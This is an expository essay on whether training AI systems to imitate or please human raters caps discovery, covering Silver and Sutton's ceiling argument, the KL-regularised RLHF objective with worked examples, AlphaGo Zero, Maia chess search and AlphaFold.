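# Is there a real tradeoff between imitating human judgment and discovering new knowledge?

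## The argument that human judgment sets a ceiling

A machine learning system can learn a skill from people or by trial and error. In imitation learning, developers train a system to predict or reproduce what people did, wrote or chose, such as the next move in a recorded game of Go or the next word of a web page. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, receives a numerical score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that scored well. The large language models behind today's chatbots are trained with both methods, and for much of their training the reward is a prediction of what human raters would like. Some researchers hold that a system trained to copy or please people cannot find anything those people would fail to appreciate, though others disagree.

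An influential version of this view comes from *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, a founder of reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton make one claim about imitation and another about ratings. The first is that human data cannot contain theorems and technologies that nobody has yet found, so copying the data "in isolation" will probably not yield superhuman ability in many important fields.

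Silver and Sutton's claim about ratings depends on what they call prejudgement. An expert looks at a system's proposed action (some health advice, say, or a suggested experiment) and decides whether it is good before it has had any effect. The reward then measures the expert's opinion. If the expert undervalues a strategy, the strategy gets a low score, training makes it rarer, and the system never reaches the outcome that would have shown the expert to be wrong. Silver and Sutton write that this "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance". Later in the same paper they drop the "usually" and write that under human-centred training "agents cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". A single counterexample would refute this later claim but not the earlier one.

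As a remedy, Silver and Sutton propose grounded rewards, which are signals that come from what happens in the world or in a formal system. A health assistant could learn from resting heart rate and sleep, a language tutor from exam results, and a materials program from simulated tensile strength. People can supply grounded rewards too. Someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, whereas an expert who reads the recipe can only prejudge it. Silver and Sutton therefore distinguish judgments made before the consequences from judgments made after them, and human opinions can be of either kind.

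Silver and Sutton also offer a thought experiment. A system trained on the reasoning of 1,000 years ago would have explained physics in theistic terms, and one trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago would have used Newton's terms. Each advance beyond those views required experiments. This is a good reason not to stop at imitation, but it gives little reason not to start there, since the people who ran those experiments had first learned from their predecessors. Silver and Sutton's own example of AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal mathematics, also started from human work. It began with around a hundred thousand human proofs and then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker.

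### Where human judgment enters training

A language model starts out as a base model, a network trained only to predict text, most of it written by people. Human judgment enters at this stage through what people chose to write down and what the developers chose to keep. The later stages are called post-training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the stages that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate these on about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked alternative answers from the model for 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer a rater would prefer. In the last stage, the language model answered 31,000 prompts with no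 new human labels, and reinforcement learning pushed it towards answers that the reward model scored highly. This kind of training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

What does the reward model's score mean? Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have scores a and b, the chance that a rater prefers A is

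exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)).

If answers A and B have equal scores, raters prefer each half the time. If A leads by one point, they prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by three points, about 95%. The score therefore measures how reliably raters pick an answer, not whether they are right to, and an idea that only a minority of raters valued gets a low score. Raters often disagree. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites an agreement rate of 72% between annotators on the InstructGPT project.

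Ratings can nonetheless teach behaviour that people can recognise but not demonstrate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the modern form of RLHF, presented a method for such tasks. Raters compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and about an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip without any demonstration. On some tasks, training on human comparisons even worked better than training on the task's true reward. The paper suggests that this may be because human feedback gives the learner better guidance along the way. This result counts against the claim that human ratings are always the inferior signal. However, these raters watched behaviour that the simulator had already played out, so they saw at least its immediate consequences, whereas a scientist scoring a proposed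 experiment has seen none.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human ratings with automatic checks. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verifier, a procedure that checks each result. Typical verifiers, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), are unit tests for code and exact matching against a known answer for mathematics. People still choose the problems, write the tests or the answer key, and decide what counts as a pass.

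Human judgment can thus enter at four places, and do different damage at each: the training data, the example answers, the ratings, and the choice of goal and checker. The data and examples determine which answers a model is likely to try, and the ratings determine which of those attempts training reinforces. The goal and checker define success, so an error there can make a capable system pursue the wrong thing, or let a faulty program pass because nobody wrote the test that would have caught it. Silver and Sutton's argument for a ceiling, in its strongest form, is about the ratings.

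### Sutton's account of discovery, and the reply to it

In 2026 Sutton returned to the subject in *AI Creativity and Discovery*, a talk recorded for a workshop on AI and science. It opens with an old joke about a reviewer who finds a piece of work both novel and good, except that the good parts are not novel and the novel parts are not good. Sutton applies this to generative AI, meaning models that learn from examples to produce similar text, images or video. Their output is partly random, which can make it novel, and partly drawn from the data, which can make it good, but Sutton argues that no part of it is both.

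He argues that such models lack a way to discover. Discovery combines three steps: variation (trying many things), evaluation (seeing which of them work) and selective retention (keeping the best). Natural selection, the scientific method and reinforcement learning all work this way. Variation can be guided, since a good scientist does not pick theories at random, but some uncertainty about the answer has to remain or there would be nothing to discover. A model trained only on examples generates variety, but when in use it cannot evaluate what it generates, so it has nothing to retain.

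The joke makes a stronger claim than the three-step account needs. A chain of known steps can form a proof that nobody has written before, and the proof will be correct because each step is. A model that samples such chains at random will occasionally produce something both novel and good, but it cannot identify which chain that was. Although "never both" is false, Sutton's point about evaluation still holds.

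The main reply is that current language models already have the missing step. During RLVR, a model samples several answers to a problem (variation), a verifier marks them (evaluation), and the training update makes the successful ones more likely (retention). The Context's *Sutton Says Supervised Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds*, a commentary on the talk, accepts the argument for models that have only learned to predict text but rejects it for systems that put such a model in a loop with tests or a proof checker. It points out that Sutton's own list of systems capable of discovery includes Claude Code, a programming tool built on a language model. Sutton concedes much of this in the talk. He acknowledges that developers have augmented some language models beyond supervised learning, and says the limitation applies only to the extent that they have not.

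Sutton's 2026 account is also more permissive than his 2025 one, because it accepts evaluation "from a person or from an explicit goal". On this account, a user who generates a batch of pictures and keeps the best has, together with the model, discovered a good picture. By the same standard, RLHF has all three steps, since the reward model evaluates and the training retains. That doesn't settle whether the evaluation is any good, which is the original question in the ceiling argument.

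The Context raises a different objection to RLVR, which is that a verifier can reward only what the model produces. If the starting model gives an answer almost no probability, training will rarely sample it, and an answer that is never sampled can't earn a reward. This would be true even with a perfect verifier, so the problem is separate from that of bad ratings.

### The objective and a worked example

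RLHF and RLVR commonly share one objective, which *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states as expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference policy. The reference policy is the model as it stood before this stage of training. Write q(y) for the probability it gives to an output y, p(y) for the probability under the model in training, and r(y) for the reward. The KL divergence is the average, over outputs drawn from p, of log(p(y)/q(y)). It is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they part. Training seeks the p that maximises

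average of r(y) under p − β × KL(p, q).

The second term is the KL penalty, and β sets its strength. Korbak and colleagues show that without this penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or divides it among several if they tie. Rafailov and colleagues use the penalty to keep the model producing the kinds of answers that the reward model scores accurately, and to preserve some variety.

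The problem has an exact solution. Define a target distribution

t(y) = q(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. A line of algebra turns the objective into β log Z − β × KL(p, t). The first part does not depend on p, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum comes when p equals t. In other words, an output's final probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β). The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to work in control theory in the 2000s, and notes that the language-model literature largely rediscovered it.

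Suppose a question has two possible answers, a conventional one with reference probability 0.99 and an unconventional one with 0.01, and let β be 0.5. Raters score the conventional answer 1 and the unconventional answer 0. The conventional answer has weight 0.99 × exp(2), or about 7.3, and the unconventional one has weight 0.01 × exp(0), or 0.01, which is 0.14% of the total weight. If the unconventional answer is actually better, and a correct reward would be 3 for it and 1 for the conventional answer, its weight becomes 0.01 × exp(6), or about 4.0, and its share rises to 36%. The table shows some variations.

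| Reference probability of the unconventional answer | Reward (conventional, unconventional) | β | Its probability after ideal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1, 0 (raters undervalue it) | 0.5 | 0.14% |
| 1% | 1, 3 (correct) | 0.5 | 36% |
| 1% | 1, 1 (both marked right) | any | 1% |
| 1 in a billion | 1, 3 (correct) | 0.5 | 5.5 in 100 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1, 3 (correct) | 0.1 | 33% |
| 1% | 1, 0 (raters undervalue it) | 0.1 | 1 in 2.2 million |

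The first two rows use the same model and penalty, so the wrong ratings alone change the result by a factor of about 260. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, a gap of one point means that only 73% of raters prefer the conventional answer, yet this is enough to cut the other answer to about a seventh of its former share. Silver and Sutton's mechanism is therefore real, and quite mild disagreement triggers it. But the other answer's share doesn't fall to zero, so "impenetrable" is too strong a word for the effect of this objective at moderate β.

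At β = 0.5, an unconventional answer with a starting probability of one in a billion stays very rare even when the reward is correct, because the penalty holds the model too close to its reference policy. Cutting β to 0.1 raises the answer's ideal share to 33%, but the formula assumes that every answer's reward has had its effect. Actual training learns from samples, and a run that draws a million answers from the starting model has about one chance in a thousand of drawing this one even once. A better checker would not remove this exploration limit. A starting model that gives a wider range of answers might help, as might a search procedure that proposes answers the model would seldom give unprompted.

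Weakening the penalty eases one limit but worsens the other. It lets a rare answer become more likely once that answer has been found and correctly rewarded, but when the ratings are wrong, it lowers the undervalued answer's probability from 0.14% to less than one in two million. Korbak and colleagues make a related distinction in general terms between misspecifying the training target and failing to reach it.

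The row with equal rewards shows the usual case in RLVR, where every correct answer gets the same reward. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, prove that the ideal solution then keeps the ratio between two correct answers the same as in the reference policy, whatever the value of β. They attribute the neglect of the rarer answer to the target itself, not to exploration. In the example at β = 0.5, the unconventional answer would need a reward about 2.3 points higher to become as likely as the conventional one. They also give 0.001 as a commonly used β, far below the values in the table. At that setting, a reward difference of 0.1 between two equally likely answers makes one more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other, so a small error in the reward can determine which answer the model gives.

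Experiments with keeping the penalty strong have been discouraging, though they used small models. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that a β of 0.04 delayed the collapse of training on mathematics problems but gave substantially lower accuracy than the paper's own method, which varies the prompts. It attributes the lower accuracy to the penalty restricting exploration. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested six values of β on a model with half a billion parameters and compared them with a method that replays correct solutions from earlier in training. On one task, PantryPlan, the strongest penalty kept more variety than replay and did slightly better on pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight sampled answers is correct. On another, MathIR, it again kept more variety, but its pass@8 fell to 0.21, compared with 0.82 for replay. A strong penalty seems to help when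 the starting model already has a broad range of good answers, but those are not the cases where one would expect discoveries.

### Strict and practical tradeoffs

The word "tradeoff" can mean two things here. A tradeoff is strict if, for a given amount of data and computing power, the most that any possible system could discover falls as the required agreement with human judgment rises. No improvement in method would remove it. A practical tradeoff is weaker. It exists when present methods lose discovery as they gain agreement (or the reverse), but some other achievable method would keep both.

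If a loss disappears when engineers change the training method, it was a practical problem and not a limit in principle. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on several public language benchmarks, a loss they call an "alignment tax". When they mixed in some of the original text-prediction training, most of the loss went away and raters liked the answers just as much. GX-Chen and colleagues changed a few lines of the training procedure to raise the reward for good answers that the reference policy rarely gives, and got more variety with no loss of quality. Neither result is about discovery as such, but both show that one can infer little about the best achievable system from a drop measured under a single training method.

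The first row of the table shows a strict tradeoff, almost by definition. If agreement means matching the scores that raters gave in advance, any system that favours an answer they undervalued agrees with them less. How much this matters depends on how many valuable answers raters undervalue, an empirical question whose answer probably varies by field. It also depends on when the raters are asked. A mathematician who would have called a line of attack hopeless may well accept the finished proof, and the expert who disliked the recipe may like the cake. If agreement means matching what people think once they have seen the result, agreement and discovery can increase together, and Silver and Sutton's argument gives no reason to expect a strict tradeoff.

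## Go and chess programs trained on human games or on self-play

Go is a good test of the ceiling argument because nobody has to rate the moves. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to enclose more of the board than the other. The rules determine the winner, so the result of a game is a grounded reward in Silver and Sutton's sense. People have also studied Go for centuries and recorded their games, and DeepMind tried both copying this human play and ignoring it.

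The developers of AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, first trained a network to predict the moves of human experts and then improved it with reinforcement learning. They trained a second network to predict the winner from any position. AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, started from random play and used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes how it learned and compares it with a network trained on human moves.

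### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero uses a single neural network. Given a board position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move and a value, which estimates how likely the current player is to win. Before each move in training, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds in all. Each simulation steps forward from the current position, and at every step it picks the move with the highest

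average value so far + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

Here P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of earlier simulations that tried it, N is the total for all moves from that position, and c is a constant that sets how closely the search follows the network. When a simulation reaches a position the search hasn't seen before, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages along the path.

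The second term shrinks as the search tries a move and grows as it tries others instead. Suppose that c is 1 and that the network gives one move a probability of 90% and another 1%. If the likelier move keeps averaging 0.1, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and an untried move counts as 0, the search first tries the unlikely move after about 250 simulations. From then on, the results of trying that move matter more than the network's first guess. A much less likely move could go untried for far longer, so in self-play the developers mixed random noise into the probabilities at the current position, with a weight of one quarter. This gives every legal move some chance of being tried, and the search can still reject the bad ones.

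After the search, the program plays a move, favouring moves that the simulations tried most often. It plays both sides until the game ends and the rules determine the winner. Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities better match how often the search tried each move, and its values better match the actual results. Every 1,000 training steps, the updated network plays 400 games against the best network so far and replaces it if it wins more than 55% of them. The best network then generates the next games. The first run produced 4.9 million games in three days.

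Much of this procedure is itself imitation, because the network learns to reproduce the choices of the search. This imitation doesn't cap the network's strength, because the search usually picks much stronger moves than the network would pick alone. Silver and colleagues measured the difference on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means about a 75% chance of winning. The final network was rated 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. Each round of training passes some of this advantage to the network, and the improved network then guides a stronger search.

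### Predicting professionals and beating them

For the comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture to predict human moves from games on KGS, an online Go server. They then tested both networks on professional games. The human-trained network's first choice matched the professional's move in 54.3% of positions, against 49.0% for the self-taught network after three days. Yet a player built on the self-taught network beat a similar player built on the human-trained one within the first 24 hours of training. The human-trained player had been stronger at the start. (Silver and colleagues are inconsistent about which network better predicts the winners of professional games. Their text gives the advantage to the human-trained one, and a table of errors gives it to the other.)

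So the network that agreed more with professionals played worse, which is consistent with the ceiling argument, but the difference in agreement was small. A program trained without any human games still chose the professional's move about half the time, on a board with 361 points. A larger version, trained for 40 days and far stronger than any human, matched professionals in 51.3% of positions. That is slightly more often than the smaller version, though its size may explain some of the increase. Apparently there was little to discover in most positions, and programs can differ greatly in strength even when their rates of agreement with professionals differ by only a few percentage points.

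AlphaGo Zero also found many of the corner sequences that professionals use, and later favored variations that were previously unknown. It learned ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners meet early, only late in its training. AlphaZero, a more general successor, learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be read from its network.

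The experiment compares imitation alone with reinforcement learning alone, so it doesn't show what happens when a system starts with imitation and then learns from results, as most language models do. AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 victory over the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol doesn't show this either, because the two programs also had different networks. When Silver and colleagues tested the design changes separately on identical data, each of the two main changes added about 600 Elo points.

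### AlphaGo Master and move 37

AlphaGo Master comes closer to answering the question because it used the same network architecture, search and reinforcement learning as AlphaGo Zero but began its training with human games. In January 2017 it beat the strongest professionals 60–0 in online games. Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, lost to it 3–0 later that year and concluded that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go", as *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* records.

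Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Master at 4,858 and AlphaGo Zero at 5,185. With a 327-point lead, AlphaGo Zero should win about 87% of games, and it won 89 of 100 in a match between them. Human data may have weakened AlphaGo Master, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect because AlphaGo Master also kept the earlier AlphaGo's hand-designed inputs and its method of playing positions out quickly to the end. AlphaGo Master and the earlier program both began with human games, yet the earlier one was rated only 3,739, more than 1,100 points lower, so starting from human games can't have been what kept it at that level.

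Even the earlier program, AlphaGo, played moves that experts did not expect, famously move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of a human playing that move. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) recalls that professional commentators at first took it for a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo. The commentators first judged the move before its effect was clear, whereas AlphaGo's reward in training depended only on who won the game.

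But people can still find moves that a human is unlikely to play. Lee Sedol won the fourth game with the help of his own move 78, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page also puts the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000. Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, thinks move 37 falls short of true invention, which would mean creating a game as deep as Go and not only a new strategy within it. People supplied the rules and the definition of winning, so these programs never had to choose a goal.

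### Adding search to a network that copies people

AlphaGo Master used human play only as a starting point. Another approach keeps a program close to human play while making it stronger. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, tried this with Maia, a family of chess networks that other researchers had trained purely to predict human moves. Each Maia network learned from about 10 million games on the website Lichess between players of similar rating. Maia1900, for example, learned from players rated 1900 to 1999.

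Jacob and colleagues added AlphaGo's kind of search to networks trained on human games, with only 50 simulations per move, and varied the constant c from the formula above. Increasing c keeps the search closer to the human-trained network's predictions and reduces the influence of the search's evaluations. This resembles the KL penalty in RLHF, with the human-trained network as the reference policy. The table gives the percentage of positions in which the program's first choice matched the human player's move. Each chess network predicted the moves of players with the rating it had learned from, and a Go network trained on professional games predicted professionals' moves.

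| Setting | Maia1100 | Maia1500 | Maia1900 | Go network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 51.1 | 52.4 | 53.2 | 57.8 |
| c = 10 | 51.2 | 52.7 | 53.6 | 58.1 |
| c = 5 | 51.3 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 58.3 |
| c = 2 | 50.8 | 52.8 | 54.3 | 58.5 |
| c = 1 | 49.5 | 51.9 | 53.8 | 58.1 |
| c = 0.5 | 47.4 | 50.1 | 52.4 | 57.1 |

For Maia1900, accuracy in predicting human moves rose from 53.2% without search to 54.3% at c = 2, then fell to 52.4% at c = 0.5. These changes are small but much larger than the standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. Jacob and colleagues also played 1,000 games at each setting between the program with search and the network alone. At most settings, search improved both strength and the prediction of human moves. At some, the program with search won more than 90% of its games and still predicted human moves better than the network alone.

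The weakest Maia networks, which only copy human moves, seem to play better than the people they learned from, provided that they choose their most probable moves. Different players make different mistakes, so the most probable move tends not to be a mistake. But the advantage disappears as the players get stronger. Maia1900 plays worse than the people it learned from except in bullet chess, where players have so little time that they rely mostly on intuition. This exception suggests that the network is missing calculation. A strong player with time to think works out what will happen after a move, but the game record shows only the move, so the network has to predict it without doing the calculation.

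Training for accuracy also treats all moves alike, although a few of them decide the game. In a hypothetical chess game with ten positions where only one move avoids defeat, a player who finds that move 98% of the time has an 82% chance of getting through all ten, while a network that finds it 93% of the time has a 48% chance. The network makes only one extra mistake every two games, which barely lowers its average accuracy, but it loses far more often.

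Search can make a program both stronger and more human because it supplies some of the missing calculation. The best value of c also depends on the player. Maia1100 predicted its players best at c = 5 and gained only 0.2 points from search, while Maia1900 did best at c = 2 and gained 1.1. Jacob and colleagues suggest that stronger players plan more deeply and respond to smaller differences in value. They also found that search helped each Maia network even more when the network had to predict players stronger than those it had learned from. A modest amount of search seems to change a program's play roughly as practice changes a person's.

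For Maia1900, then, a tradeoff between strength and likeness to people can begin only at around c = 2. A developer who starts from pure imitation can increase both until that point. After it, any further gain in strength makes the program less like players of that rating, although it may still become more like better players. Jacob and colleagues did not test the programs against people or look for new strategies, so their results concern playing strength and not discovery. The results do show that a system trained by imitation can be weak because it copies people incompletely, so its weakness doesn't necessarily mark the limit of what people know.

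### What players learned from the programs

Human judgment can change as players study programs that find better moves, and Go records show how their play changed. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to compare the winning chances after each human move with those after the program's best move. The quality of human play changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat top professionals and similar programs became available.

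Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games. That move had tended to come later and later as the record of past games grew, but it started to come earlier after the programs arrived. Before then, these new moves scored on average 0.61 points lower than familiar ones on the paper's index of quality. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and new moves by 1.11, so new moves scored only 0.09 points lower on average.

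Memorising whole sequences from the program cannot explain all of the players' improvement. Shin and colleagues found that the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice had also improved. So had moves 21 to 50, by which point nearly every game has reached a new position, and replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's line. The measure is biased, however, because it uses KataGo to rate moves, so any shift towards the program's style could count as an improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that strengthens the case that the programs caused the improvement. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside did.

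The programs changed the start of the game much less. Beheim (2025) studied the first two moves of 118,348 human games played between 1600 and 2024 in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*. The mix of openings shifted abruptly in 2018, but within a few years the pace of change returned to its earlier level, and no new family of openings appeared. Young professionals had led a far larger burst of experiment in the early 1930s, without computers. Beheim's result is compatible with that of Shin and colleagues if players mostly kept the familiar first moves and changed what they did next. Imitation can also narrow play when people copy machines. Even in the first moves, one common family of openings has lost variety since the programs arrived, and Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reported in 2026 that professionals train daily by replicating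 the program's suggestions instead of developing their own style.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people chess ideas taken directly from AlphaZero's network. They represented a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, and looked for directions along which activity was higher in the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose than in lines it rejected. They kept only concepts that were teachable and new. A concept counted as teachable if a weaker version of AlphaZero improved on unseen positions after training on examples of it. It counted as new if the network's activity in AlphaZero's games could account for it better than the network's activity in human games.

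Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts. In one, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first put it on g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then withdrew it to e3. This seemingly pointless detour weakens Black's king by drawing the pawn forward. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad exchange, and come out ahead. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved.

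The grandmasters first solved 13 of 52 puzzles. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they solved 24 of 51 new puzzles on the same concepts. All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Performance rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. With four players and no comparison group, this is only a proof of concept, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. The first round may have prompted the players to look for stranger moves, and answers counted as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's. But the players' comments suggest that they could value ideas they had failed to find. They described the moves as "clever" and "not natural", and one, after seeing a solution, called it a "very nice idea which is hard to spot".

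## How AlphaFold learned from measurements of proteins

A Go program can learn by playing itself because the rules of Go determine who wins. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins has no similarly easy way to check its predictions. Proteins are chains of amino acids that carry out most of the functions of living cells. Each chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines its function, and the protein structure problem is to predict this shape from the sequence of amino acids. Experimenters can measure a protein's shape, for instance by firing X-rays at a crystal of it, but the work can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that around 100,000 unique proteins had known structures, compared with billions of known sequences. Simulations of the physics of folding were too slow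 and too inaccurate to supply the missing structures.

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 relies mostly on supervised learning, or training on inputs paired with correct outputs. Its main input is the protein's sequence, lined up with related sequences from other organisms. The aligned sequences contain clues about the protein's shape because amino acids that touch tend to change together over evolution. Lee and Porter (2026) report in *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* that about 98% of the pairs that change together are close in space.

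The correct outputs for training AlphaFold 2 were measured structures released up to April 2018 in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive. For each protein, the network predicted the positions of the atoms. The training procedure laid the prediction over the measured structure many times, lining up a different amino acid each time, and penalised the distances between predicted and measured atoms. The network also had to fill in amino acids that the developers had hidden in the sequences of related proteins.

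Jumper and colleagues also trained AlphaFold 2 on some of its own predictions. They first trained a network on the PDB and used it to predict shapes for 355,993 more sequences. They then trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of its examples from the high-confidence predictions and 25% from the PDB. The first network had used the full set of related sequences, but the new one had to reach the same answer from a sample of them. AlphaGo Zero also learned from its own search, but the results of games could correct its mistakes. In AlphaFold 2's training, only the measured structures from the PDB could counteract a confident mistake in the predictions. The extra data raised accuracy considerably, although training on the PDB alone had already made the network highly accurate.

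### The CASP14 test and later systems

Since 1994, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has tested methods for predicting protein structures every two years. The organisers find structures that experimenters have just solved, or are about to solve, and give competitors only the sequences, so competitors can't copy the answers or adjust their methods to fit them. Independent assessors, who may not compete in the category they judge, compare the predictions with the measurements.

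A common measure of error lays the predicted structure over the measured one as closely as possible and computes

√(average of d²),

where d is the distance between the predicted and measured positions of one particular carbon atom in each amino acid. At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 ångströms on 87 protein domains (sections that fold as units), leaving out the worst-fitting 5% of amino acids. The next best of the 146 entries had a median error of 2.8 ångströms. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. Jumper and colleagues also tested AlphaFold 2 on 3,144 protein chains from newer PDB entries with no close relative in the training data, and found a median error of 1.46 ångströms.

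AlphaFold 2 was much weaker on proteins whose shape depends on contact with different chains. By 2022, methods built around it had greatly improved predictions of these multi-chain complexes. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) cites a test in which AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of small molecules within 2 ångströms of their measured positions, compared with 38% for the best earlier method. Given the binding site on the protein, it reached 93%, compared with about 60% for AutoDock Vina, a program that calculates the fit from physics.

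The original problem is close to solved for single domains. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* (2025) found that competitors in the 2024 round got the fold of every target right. But CASP (2026) saw signs of a plateau in that round, and devoted the next one to areas where deep learning still struggles, including antibodies bound to their targets and proteins with several shapes. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now offers more than 260 million predicted structures, the great majority for proteins whose structures nobody has measured.

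### Copying measurements and copying opinions

AlphaFold 2 and the network that predicted Go professionals' moves both learned by reproducing recorded examples. The Go network learned from players' judgments of the best move, which may have been wrong, whereas AlphaFold 2 learned from measurements of where a protein's atoms were, which can contradict what the experimenter expected. A network trained on such measurements can pick up regularities that no biologist knows. No biologist could look at a protein's sequence and write down its shape to within an ångström, so AlphaFold 2 can't have become accurate by copying that skill from people.

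AlphaFold 2 predicted most of the CASP14 structures well, even though they weren't in the PDB entries used to train it, because the same regularities held in the proteins it had learned from. So the ceiling doesn't come from supervised learning itself. Silver co-wrote both the AlphaFold 2 paper and the argument for a ceiling, and the two are consistent if the ceiling comes from learning people's prejudgements.

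AlphaFold is harder than AlphaGo or AlphaProof to reconcile with Sutton's claim that a system trained only on examples cannot evaluate what it produces, and so cannot discover. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports that he counts all three among the systems "capable of true creativity and true discovery". AlphaGo can test its results against the rules of Go, and AlphaProof can use a proof checker, but AlphaFold 2 predicts a new protein's shape without testing it against the protein. A final physics-based calculation tidies up the prediction but doesn't make it more accurate.

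AlphaFold 2 does have a confidence score, which estimates how accurate each part of a prediction is. Five versions of the network each predict the structure, and the system keeps the prediction with the highest score. This is variation, evaluation and retention on a small scale. But the network also learned to produce the score through supervised learning, by comparing its predictions with PDB structures. Sutton can keep AlphaFold on the list only if he accepts that supervised learning can supply the evaluation. That seems right in this case, because the score is informative. Its correlation with measured accuracy was 0.76 on 10,795 newer protein chains.

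A correct prediction can be a discovery before an experiment confirms it if there is good reason to believe it, which a lucky guess lacks. Blind tests can provide that reason by showing how often predictions of a given kind are right. A biologist can rely on a confident prediction for an ordinary single-domain protein much as an astronomer relies on a calculated eclipse, so it is fair to call the prediction the discovery and the experiment its confirmation. If AlphaFold's confidence score is low, or it often fails on proteins of that kind, the prediction is only a hypothesis. The structures AlphaFold discovers this way are new facts of a familiar kind, and they come with no new explanation of why proteins fold as they do.

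Some newer systems rely more heavily on generating candidate structures and selecting among them. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places at CASP17 in November 2026. Its program, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction engines in parallel and chooses among their structures. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (2026) found that coding agents, which are more general systems, chose between their own attempts barely better than chance. The agents predicted structures reasonably well when they could consult databases of sequences and structures, but much worse without them.

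### What people chose to measure and count

DeepMind chose to work on protein structure prediction, which CASP's co-founder John Moult calls "a good problem where they could show whether they succeeded or not" in Randolph's *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (2026). Moult said in 2020 that AlphaFold had "largely solved" structure prediction, but he adds that several related problems remain open, such as how proteins change shape as they work.

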